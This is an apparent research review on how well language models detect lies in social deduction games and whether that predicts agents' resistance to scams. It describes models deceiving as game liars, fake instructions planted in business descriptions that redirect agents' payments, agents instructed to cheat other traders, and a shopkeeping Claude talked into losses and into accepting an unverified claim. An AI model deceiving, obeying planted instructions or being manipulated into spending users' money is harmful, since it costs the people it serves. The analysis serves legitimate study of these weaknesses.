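Two of the comparisons below use the same set of human games. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, recruited 460 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Recruits watched a video about the rules, passed a quiz and earned $2.50 plus a bonus for waiting. The researchers analysed 44 text-only games, which averaged nearly ten players, usually including two mafiosi, and had no Seer or Doctor. Each day the players had two and a half minutes to talk before they voted.

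The mafia won twice as often as the bystanders. Some mafiosi said it was too early to eliminate anyone, although they knew everyone's role. Others cast suspicion on bystanders or invented motives for them. One mafioso suggested that a player had killed Erin because she had accused him the day before.

Ibraheem and colleagues studied whether models could identify the mafia from chat alone. They trained versions of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, on 39 games and tested them on the other five. These models are now outdated, but the results show how little models of that size could learn from the text. When the researchers labelled as mafia the ten players each model ranked most suspicious across the five games, the better models were right about five. Their accuracy was 74%, the same as labelling every player a bystander.

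The models were more useful for ranking suspects within a game. The best one ranked an average of 1.8 players as more suspicious than each mafioso, compared with 3.4 for random ranking and 0.5 for perfect ranking. (The published ranks appear to start at zero.) In one game, the GPT-2 model gave a bystander a 98% chance of being mafia. That player kept naming and accusing others, as mafiosi had done in the training games.

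### GPT-4 and the bystanders' votes

Yoo and Kim (2024), in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, tested GPT-4 on 31 transcripts from 15 of these games. Each transcript stopped at the end of a particular day, and most games appeared more than once. In the test designed for comparison with people, GPT-4 had to name the living player most likely to be mafia. They compared its answers with the share of bystanders' votes that had gone to a mafioso, excluding abstentions.

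| Transcript up to | GPT-4 right | Bystanders' votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 33% |
| Day 3 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 33% |
| Day 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 15% |
| All | 14 of 31 (45%) | 31% |

Yoo and Kim conclude that GPT-4 surpassed human accuracy. (Their text puts human accuracy at 28.8%, perhaps because it pools all the votes, while the table averages over transcripts.) But the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-4's score of 14 out of 31 runs from 29% to 62%, which includes the human score. That interval is too narrow, because the 31 transcripts come from only 15 games. GPT-4 and the bystanders did equally well on day 2, and about half of GPT-4's overall lead comes from the four transcripts that reach day 4. Without those four, GPT-4 was right 41% of the time and the bystanders 33%.

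The bystanders may not have done much better than guessing. If a game starts with ten players and loses one each night and one each day, a bystander voting on the second day chooses among six other players. A random vote would hit a mafioso 33% of the time if both mafiosi were still alive and 17% of the time if only one was.

GPT-4 and the players also had different information:

- Each transcript ran until the announcement of that day's exile, so GPT-4 could apparently read votes that the people were still casting.
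- The players knew their own role and learned the role of everyone who left the game. Yoo and Kim removed those roles from GPT-4's transcripts.
- GPT-4 had no vote and only had to name its best suspect, while a player might vote with the group to avoid a tie.

The games had also been public since 2022, so GPT-4 might have seen some of them in training, although Yoo and Kim replaced the players' names with codes and shuffled them. The test suggests that GPT-4 could read a short game about as well as the paid novices who played it, and perhaps better, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with experienced players.

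In another test, the models had to name both mafiosi, including any who had already left the game. GPT-4 named at least one in 81% of transcripts and both in 19%. GPT-3.5 named at least one in 42% and never named both. Yoo and Kim report that random guessing would name at least one 33% of the time and both 1.7% of the time, but they based this on choosing from 12 players even when the game had fewer. With ten players, random guessing names at least one mafioso 38% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was much clearer than any difference between GPT-4 and people.

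### Agreeing with the best player

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder standard by comparing models with strong players. Its dataset, WereBench, draws on more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf competition, and covers 48 players and 15 versions of the rules. In each test, a model received the public information available at a key moment and had to match what the winning side's most valuable player had done.

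The test, WereAlign, has seven tasks. In five of them, the model chooses one of nine answers, so guessing would score 11%. In the other two, it votes and names the players on the opposing side. The table shows the scores of four of the 15 models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring roles | 62% | 52% | 48% | 28% |
| Choosing a strategy | 77% | 66% | 69% | 38% |
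| Reasoning about deception | 70% | 53% | 50% | 23% |
| Choosing a persuasive statement | 88% | 80% | 79% | 35% |
| Weighing alternative actions | 64% | 52% | 52% | 34% |
| Voting like the best player | 73% | 62% | 78% | 36% |
| Naming the opposing side | 56% | 62% | 58% | 50% |

Eight of the 15 models averaged below 50% on the multiple-choice tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that models are worse at reasoning about deception and alternative actions than at producing persuasive language. This pattern is clear for the three larger models in the table.

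Song and colleagues report no human score, so these results don't show that the models did worse than people. Most tasks use the best player's own choices as the answer key, so that player would score 100% on them even after a mistake. Another strong player might have voted differently for a good reason. Interpreting a model's 62% requires knowing how often a second *Panda Kill* player, given the same information, would agree with the first.

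Only the last task in the table compares answers with the players' true roles. The deception task tests both recognizing lies and choosing good ones, because the wolves sometimes won. In one sample question from the strategy task, the correct answer is a wolf's plan to hint that his partner should give himself up and to point out which players to kill. A correct answer here would show skill at planning as a werewolf rather than at detecting one.

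Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have had an advantage on the five multiple-choice tasks, because Song and colleagues used it to write the questions and the wrong answers. It finished first on all five. On the two tasks without written options, it came second for voting and fifth for naming opponents.

In a small experiment, Song and colleagues tested more directly whether persuasive speech misled the models. They replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries and kept the public evidence the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on the voting and opponent tasks rose from about 50% to 53%, GPT-5's rose by less than one point, and GPT-5-nano's fell slightly. The researchers suggest that some models treat other players' persuasive statements as instructions. That could explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's result, but summaries are also shorter and easier to follow, and a three-point change is within the variation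 between its runs.

### Expert votes in Secret Hitler

Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, compared models with competitive Secret Hitler players, using about 1,000 games from an online site. In each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. Once the group has enacted three fascist policies, the fascists win if the players elect Hitler as chancellor.

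Bauer had models replay the last round of human games, first choosing a chancellor and then voting. He counted a vote only when the model and the human expert had chosen chancellors from the same party (or, in a stricter version, with the same role). The table uses the party version.

| Player | Votes matching the expert's |
|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B, without extended reasoning | 62.3% |
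| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.7% |
| Random choice | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% |

Bauer attributes the 59.7% to Llama 3.1 70B in his abstract but names Llama 3.3 70B in his results and list of models. Because a simple program agreed with the experts far more often than the models did, he concludes that the models were easily overwhelmed or persuaded.

The program always votes yes when it plays a liberal, and when it plays a fascist it votes no unless a fascist is on the ticket. It never judges whether anyone is lying, so matching the experts 86.7% of the time evidently doesn't require lie detection.

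The experts also sometimes voted badly. About half the human games in Bauer's dataset ended when Hitler was elected chancellor. The fascists are a minority, so at least one liberal must have voted for him each time. If the replayed rounds resemble the rest of the dataset, many of the reference votes came from liberals whom the fascists had fooled. A model that correctly identified Hitler and voted no would have lost points for disagreeing with them.

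Bauer tested the models' beliefs about roles separately, in five-player games against four programs that chose their actions using reputation scores and chatted using a language model. When playing as liberals, the models identified 14% to 44% of the other players' exact roles. Bauer gives 37.5% as the score for random guessing, but two of the other four players were liberals, so calling everyone a liberal would have scored 50%. The best model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, identified 61% of fascists and 36% of Hitlers, roles that a player who called everyone a liberal would never identify. Bauer did not ask people to identify roles in the same way.

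In his voting data, players with an Elo rating above 1650 approved fewer governments in the first three rounds than lower-rated players did, so the choice of human players affects how a model compares.

| Player | Yes votes, rounds 1–3 | Yes votes, round 8 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated people | 65% | 48% |
| Lower-rated people | 72% | 49% |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 72% | 45% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 52% |
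| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 83% |

By this measure, the two reasoning models began much like the weaker human players, while Gemma 3 12B approved nearly everything. Bauer thinks that training models to be helpful makes them too agreeable. But players can also vote yes without trusting the proposed government, because early governments give them information. The people mostly played seven-player games against one another, whereas the models played five-player games against programs, so the proposals they voted on weren't comparable. This difference also makes it hard to interpret Bauer's finding that human games lasted about 13 rounds and the models' games about eight.

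### The same detector on human and model games

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) reversed the usual comparison by keeping the detector the same and changing the liars. GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of 28 human Mafia games collected by Ibraheem and colleagues and 35 games in which GPT-4o played all ten seats, and named two suspects in each. The table gives the number of transcripts in which it named at least one mafioso and the number in which it named both, calculated from the published percentages.

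| Transcript up to | At least one, GPT-4o games | At least one, human games | Both, GPT-4o games | Both, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0 | 3 |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 3 | 3 |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 4 | 4 |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 | 1 |
| All | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) | 9 (8%) | 11 (13%) |
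| Random guessing | 38% | 40% | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do and describe the result as consistent across days, but on day 4 the detector did better on the GPT-4o games. They report no significance test. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, an overall gap at least as large as 52% versus 59% would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the transcripts overlap, with the day 3 transcript of a game containing the day 2 transcript.

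If the gap is real, differences between the games could explain it without any difference in lying. In the original 44 human games, 72 players never wrote a message, and 69 of them were bystanders. A detector could therefore do better by never naming a silent player. The average game had about eight players who spoke, two of them mafia. Picking two of those eight at random would find at least one mafioso 46% of the time, compared with 38% when picking from all ten players. That advantage is larger than the gap between the human and GPT-4o games. The GPT-4o games averaged 269 messages, so few of their players can have stayed silent.

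The human games also began with a night, while the GPT-4o games began with a day. By the end of any given day, the human transcript therefore contained one more mafia victim, whom the detector could rule out. With ten players, one known innocent raises the chance of guessing at least one mafioso from 38% to 42%.

The amount of text differed even more. People wrote about six words per message and GPT-4o wrote 110. Multiplied by the number of messages, that comes to roughly 430 words in a human game and 29,500 in a GPT-4o game. Kao and colleagues reject the possibility that the longer transcripts overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as the games went on. But later transcripts also contain more votes and night victims, and this evidence could have raised accuracy even if the extra talk made detection harder.

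A mafioso's chance of escaping also depends on how guilty the bystanders look. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not. Something similar could happen in Mafia. If every GPT-4o player questions motives and calls for closer scrutiny, the bystanders will look as suspicious as the mafiosi, and a mafioso could escape without being good at lying.

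The detector sometimes made mistakes even when the mafia hadn't fooled it. In one game it correctly named River as mafia, then also named Elliot, a bystander, partly because Elliot had accused River and voted against him. Accusing a real mafioso is usually evidence that a player is innocent.

The study is at most weak evidence that GPT-4o was harder to catch than paid novices. Researchers could test whether GPT-4o lies better than people by having it play one mafioso in a game with human players, limiting everyone to messages of similar length, and comparing how often the others vote for it and for a human mafioso. This would also show whether the people recognized it as a machine, which could change how they voted.

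### People and models in the same game

Having people and models play against each other avoids some of these problems, because both sides face the same rules at the same time. In *Human vs LLM*, Tinke and von Mentlen (2025) had people play against GPT-4o in *Guess vs. AI*, where players ask questions to identify a target. GPT-4o won 63.5% of 85 games and needed nine questions to find the target, compared with 17 for people. The paper calls this a social deduction game, but the result shows only that GPT-4o asked more efficient questions, not whether either side recognized a lie.

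GRAIL's side beat human liars in 67% of its Avalon games. These games come closer to a real comparison because GRAIL had a human teammate who faced the same liars. GRAIL voted more accurately than people did, but it relied on a separate program, so the games don't show what a language model can do by itself. The people were student volunteers, and GRAIL's advantage might not extend to experienced players.

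The next table puts these comparisons together with the earlier one from Diplomacy. The years are those of the studies.

| Study | Game | Model and year | Human group | What was compared | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Kim | Mafia | GPT-4, 2024 | Paid recruits | One suspect named by GPT-4, bystanders' actual votes | GPT-4, 45% to 31%, but the gap could be chance |
| Song and colleagues | Werewolf | 15 models including GPT-5, 2025 | Televised players | Agreement with the winning side's best player, and true roles | Unknown, no human score |
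| Bauer | Secret Hitler | Llama 3.3 70B and others, 2025 | Competitive online players | Agreement with experts' final votes | Unknown, since some of the experts' votes were mistakes |
| Kao and colleagues | Mafia | GPT-4o as players, GPT-4 Turbo as detector, 2026 | Paid recruits | How often the detector found human and model mafiosi | GPT-4o slightly harder to catch, but the gap could be chance |
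| Tinke and von Mentlen | *Guess vs. AI* | GPT-4o, 2025 | Human opponents | Wins and questions needed | GPT-4o, but not at detecting lies |
| GRAIL | Avalon | GRAIL, 2025 | Student volunteers | Votes on teams that might contain Evil players | GRAIL, with help from a separate program |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Diplomacy | GPT-4 with feedback, 2024 | Online players | F1 for lies | GPT-4, 0.30 to 0.25, but it saw later orders |

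Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose language models in the table, so the older models' scores are not estimates of what current systems can do. This applies even to the 2026 study by Kao and colleagues, which used much older models as both players and detector. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the same Mafia games, which shows how quickly such scores can go out of date.

None of these studies compares a 2026 frontier model with people judging the same transcripts. *AVCORP* doesn't either, because it didn't test the frontier models on games played by people, and it has no human score for the synthetic games.

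The human Mafia games could provide a fairer test. A current model would read each game up to just before a vote, from one bystander's point of view and with the roles of eliminated players included. It would then name one living suspect, and researchers would compare that choice with the bystander's vote. Asking bystanders privately whom they suspect would be better, since a vote may not reflect what the player believes, but that would require new games. A precise answer would also require new games, because researchers would need roughly 160 independent judgments each from the model and from people to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 45% from one of 30%, and the 44 original games contain far fewer independent situations.

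## Whether game results predict resistance to being conned

A model that finds werewolves as well as people do might still send its user's money to a scammer, because avoiding a con takes more than recognizing a lie. Suppose an AI agent is booking a flat for its user, and the landlord wants a deposit paid to a private account. The agent has to notice, unprompted, that the offer might be fraudulent. It has to check what it can, such as whether the deposit counts towards the rent, and hold on to the money even if the landlord says other people are waiting. It also has to keep paying honest landlords, or it can't book flats for its user.

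Games test the middle of this process. A villager in Werewolf has to weigh claims against evidence and stick to a conclusion while others argue against it. But villagers don't have to notice that someone might be lying, because they know from the rules that there are deceivers, and usually also how many there are and what they want.

### Arguments for and against transfer

Game results are worth taking seriously mainly because the liars adapt. A fixed collection of fraudulent messages goes out of date, and a model may have seen it in training. A werewolf invents a lie to fit what the villagers have just said, and has a strong incentive to be convincing. Researchers also know who lied, which they seldom do with real cons. Mistakes cost nobody any money, which is part of the appeal of Google's proposal to use Werewolf as a safety test.

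Some of the reasoning also looks the same in games and in real cons. Asking what a speaker would gain from a false promise makes sense both in Diplomacy and when renting a flat. The Clocktower town that trusted Harper after he sacrificed an accomplice made much the same mistake as an investor who trusts a fraudster after receiving one small payout.

There is little evidence that the skill carries over. Training on some social deduction games typically brought only modest gains on others, and nobody has tested the *AVCORP* detectors outside Avalon.

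One objection to using game results to predict resistance to cons is that players are told liars are present. Another is that games have a limited set of possibilities. An Avalon player can list every possible pair of Evil players, whereas a buyer can't list every way a seller might cheat. But a buyer can look up a company, read its terms or wait a day, which a villager in Werewolf can't do. Games therefore give little practice in getting evidence from somewhere other than the person making the claim, which may be the best defence against a con.

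The liars in these studies also differ from con artists. Most were language models, which in Among Us mostly hedged, while the people who write fraudulent websites often make specific false claims.

Games also penalize players little for distrusting honest people. Exiling an innocent villager hurts the village, but a villager usually has to suspect somebody, and a third of the other players may be werewolves. By contrast, a buyer who deals mostly with honest sellers loses a good purchase nearly every time they wrongly suspect one.

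How much these objections matter depends on how a model gets a good game score. If it checks claims against the record, doing the same elsewhere could protect it from being conned. If it suspects everyone, the same suspicion could make it less useful outside the game without making it much safer.

### When liars are rare

Suppose a detector catches 70% of liars and wrongly flags 20% of honest people. The table shows its results for two groups of 1,000 people, one with about the same share of liars as a social deduction game and one where liars are rare.

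| | 40% are liars | 1% are liars |
|---|---|---|
| Liars | 400 | 10 |
| Liars flagged | 280 | 7 |
| Honest people flagged | 120 | 198 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 70% | 3.4% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5. In the first group, the odds rise from 400 to 600 to 280 to 120. In the second, they rise from 10 to 990 to only 7 to 198. Game results might help estimate the 3.5 if liars outside the game are similar, but the 70% precision applies only where about 40% of people are lying. If the detector still caught 70% of liars, it could flag only 0.7% of honest people in the second group for half of its flags to be correct.

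A flag that is wrong 97% of the time can still be useful if it leads to a check instead of a refusal. Suppose a con costs $500, a check that settles the matter costs $5, and turning away an honest seller costs $20. In the second group, checking all 205 flagged people costs $1,025 and prevents $3,500 in losses, for a net gain of $2,475. Refusing to deal with them prevents the same losses but gives up $3,960 in honest business, for a net loss of $460.

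### Trusting by default

According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (Levine, 2014), people don't look for lies all the time because they passively presume that others are honest. Someone in this default state hasn't considered whether a statement is a lie. Truth bias is slightly broader, since it also covers people who consider the question and still believe the statement too readily.

According to the theory, this is sensible because most people are honest most of the time, and communication would be slow if listeners examined every remark. But it also means that a liar can often succeed because nothing makes the listener suspicious.

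Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, on which people reason in a roughly Bayesian way from whatever information they have. The two accounts agree on much of how people behave, but they suggest different views of the games. If people are always weighing evidence, a Werewolf player judges speakers the same way a shopper judges a seller, but starts with a higher estimate that someone is lying. If people instead believe others by default, the rules of Werewolf make players suspicious before the first speech, so the game can't show whether they would have become suspicious unprompted.

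Early language models seemed to have this kind of default. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that GPT-4 did not suspect deception when nobody asked it to judge honesty. When the researchers asked, the models they tested called 67% to 99% of statements true, compared with 59% to 64% for people.

Detection also depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker at the start. In the customer-service scenarios of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the customer's initial trust barely changed how often a model lied, but it strongly affected whether the lie was detected and whether it succeeded.

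### Truth bias when someone asks

Truth bias is less uniform in later models. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, collected 4,800 judgments from eight models and found less truth bias in reasoning models than in others. They describe even the reasoning models as more truth-biased than people, but the gap may be small. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, reports that the reasoning models called 59.3% of statements true on average, compared with about 57% for the people in Bond and DePaulo's review, assuming truths and lies were equally common there.

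Jittham asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made opposite kinds of mistakes. The last three columns show how accurate each would be, based on its scores, if different shares of the reviews were fake.

| Model | Genuine reviews believed | Fakes caught | Accuracy, 1% fake | Accuracy, 50% fake | Accuracy, 70% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
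| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 97% | 56% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 80% | 41% | 60.5% | 68% |

Neither model would be much use as a fraud detector. Claude looks slightly better than GPT-4.1 in the balanced test and much better when most reviews are fake. When only 1% are fake, GPT-4.1 is right far more often, but only because it labels nearly every review genuine.

Jittham also tested how the models responded to pressure by telling them their answer was wrong, whatever it had been, and asking them to reconsider. All six reportedly became less accurate and called more reviews genuine. This may be right, but the published numbers are inconsistent. Jittham reports that GPT-4.1 changed 31 of its 200 answers and that its share of "truthful" verdicts rose from 92.5% to 96.5%. But it had called only 15 reviews fake at first, so at least 16 of the changes must have been from genuine to fake, and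 the share should have fallen at least slightly. On average, 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3.

Other models tend to accuse. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. Overall, the model was more inclined than people to call a statement a lie, and much less accurate, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends. MSUToday (2025) describes the sample as more than 19,000 AI participants, but these were personas played by one model, so the results are weak evidence about other models.

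The wording of a prompt can change whether a model is biased towards calling texts truthful or deceptive. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, simple prompts produced a truth bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made smaller models, especially Mistral-7B, more likely to call texts deceptive, but GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed truth-biased under every type of prompt.

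*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and gave them material about theories of deception to use in their judgments. Material on truth-default theory generally led them to call more statements true, whether or not they were. Material on the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, made them more likely to judge statements as lies in four of five datasets. Accuracy on a set of interviews about cheating varied by more than 40 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on average both the most accurate model and the most truth-biased, so a stronger truth bias doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

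Some models, but not all, therefore trust too much until someone mentions lying and then accuse too much. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly everything as genuine even when asked about fakes, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected too much. All of these tests required a verdict, though, and an agent with a task to finish may never consider whether someone is lying.

### A shopkeeper that wanted to please

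Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, staff talked it into selling goods, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got better tools, a rule to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and an AI manager running on the same model. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

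Claudius remained easy to exploit. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, so these replaced some of the discounts and free items.

During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organization supported one choice. Claudius accepted this without evidence and soon announced that a human colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The project's supervisors had to step in. Anthropic later handed Claudius over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who also found ways to get free goods.

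Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because Claudius behaved like a friend trying to be nice. If so, better lie detection might not have helped much. Claudius could have doubted the claim about the vote and still gone along with it to please a colleague.

These are anecdotes from one shop, with no count of failed attempts. The customers knew they were dealing with an AI, enjoyed testing it and tried for months, so an ordinary shop would probably face fewer attempts. The project also changed models, tools and instructions together, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

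### Markets run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured manipulation more systematically. In Microsoft's simulated market, AI assistants ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and other AI agents represented the businesses. Some businesses' descriptions contained false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or text posing as instructions. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

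The manipulation had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted it, and the manipulative business typically received less than one payment, although one type of fake instruction raised Gemini's average to 1.6 payments in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and fake instructions often redirected all of their payments.

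In separate tests with reliable search results, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers, so they evidently hadn't protected themselves by refusing to buy.

But resisting false descriptions didn't make the assistants choose carefully. Every model strongly preferred the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. In some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. A dishonest business could benefit from this by replying quickly. An assistant that ignored descriptions would also have seemed to resist manipulation, so the low payments don't prove that a model recognized any false claim.

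Anthropic was using the same Claude model by the later part of Project Vend. Resisting a false advertisement from a stranger may be easier than resisting a friendly colleague who keeps asking.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents bought and sold goods for their users. Each market ran for 30 days, then a test model took over 20 of the agents for another week. The other 80 continued with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the market.

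Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the seller had overstated an item's condition or didn't have it. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for sellers using GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods the sellers had never had.

These figures show that dishonest agents could profit from other agents, but they don't measure how gullible the buyers were, since more deals may have gone wrong just because sellers cheated more often. Buyers couldn't inspect shipped goods, and inspecting an item in person returned the quality value stored with its listing, so buyers may have had no way to expose some false claims. Agents failed more clearly in the original markets, where they sometimes confirmed deals without the required evidence, even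 though nobody had told any trader to cheat.

In Project Deal, another market experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, agents traded real goods for a week. The agents' claims were not checked against records of ownership and condition, so the experiment gives no comparable rate.

### Scam websites during ordinary errands

In the most direct recent test, *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones on their own servers. They gave agents ordinary requests, such as booking a rental, without mentioning fraud. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying, even if it had expressed doubts. In a separate run, they asked the same models to look around each site and decide whether it was a scam.

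| Model | Deceived during the task | Stopped and warned the user | Recognized scams when asked | False alarms when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% |

When asked directly, the models recognized 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. But the models that recognized more scams tended to be deceived more often, with a correlation of about 0.3 across the six models. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognized the fewest and was among the least often deceived, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognized 98% and was deceived most often. Six models are too few to establish a relationship, and five of them recognized between 96% and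 100% of the scams, which makes them hard to rank.

Even so, this result is a reason to be cautious about game scores. The direct question and the errands used the same models and websites, yet the answers didn't show which agents would lose money. Werewolf involves different lies and a different task, so a score from it may be even less useful for predicting those losses.

In 220 of the 492 cases where a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One questioned a deposit to a private owner and paid it anyway, although the site stated that the money wouldn't count towards the rental. Deceived agents that expressed concern usually said they continued because the user had asked them to, and sometimes treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. The Mini-Mafia villager likewise voted against her own stated belief.

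The agents went along with 28% of scams that involved payments but only 2% of those aimed at getting passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. A single score for resistance to being conned would hide this difference.

The agents also did little checking. Only 13 of the 492 deceived agents opened a page of contact details, terms, reviews or company information after the decisive warning sign appeared. When the researchers explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

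For three of the models, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. The agents were deceived 24 percentage points less often, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell by only 3 points. With the warning, Qwen3.8 Flash stopped and reported 99% of scams, up from 81%. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

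Werewolf and Avalon resemble the version with the warning. A game might therefore predict fairly well how a model behaves when it has been warned about fraud, but much less well how it behaves on an ordinary task without a warning. Training on games would be worth the expense only if it reduced fraud more than the one-sentence warning does.

The low false-alarm rates suggest that current models don't flag sites indiscriminately when someone mentions scams, but the sample of honest sites is small. A model with no false alarms on 53 sites could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The six models averaged about 4%. If one site in a hundred were a scam, a detector that caught 97% of scams and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest sites would be right in only about a fifth of its warnings.

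The researchers also made the scams easier to spot by ensuring that a warning sign always appeared before the final step, which meant adding one themselves on about half the scam sites. The fake websites couldn't change their story in response to an agent's doubts, as a human fraudster or a werewolf could. The study had no human comparison, so an 11% failure rate may be better or worse than an ordinary shopper's.

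### A test that would settle it

None of these studies tested its models on both social deduction games and resistance to fraud or manipulation. A few models appear in both kinds of research, but they provide little evidence about whether game results predict resistance to being conned. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser in *LieCraft* and resisted most of the manipulation in Magentic Marketplace. GPT-4.1 also resisted manipulation there, but when it played a wolf in Mittal's game, it often helped the Jester win.

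A proper test would use about 25 models. Each would play the games on the uninformed side, against the same set of deceivers, some of them human, and privately report whom it suspected before each vote. Each model would then run ordinary errands with no mention of fraud. The researchers would record how much money it lost and how many honest tasks it completed, then repeat the errands with a one-sentence warning.

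With 25 models, a correlation of 0.6 between game scores and resistance to fraud would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.8, much narrower than the interval for Fu's nine models. The researchers would also have to adjust for general ability, since a model that is better at everything will probably do well on both tests even if the two tests have nothing else in common.

A correlation still wouldn't show that practice at the games helps. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on social deduction games and another, for equally long, on games without deception. If scams deceived the second copy 22% of the time, roughly the average in *ScamWorld*, about 480 scam encounters per copy would usually be enough to detect a fall to 15%. Using the same scams for both copies would reduce the number needed, and *ScamWorld* already has 377 scam tasks. It would need many more honest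 sites, because showing that the false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest sites with no false alarms.

Comparing the two copies' behaviour would also show whether the model had learned from the games to check claims or only to be suspicious. Either way, it should lose less money to fraud. A model that had learned to check claims should also read the terms more often and complete as many honest purchases as before, whereas one that was only more suspicious would back out of more purchases from honest sellers.
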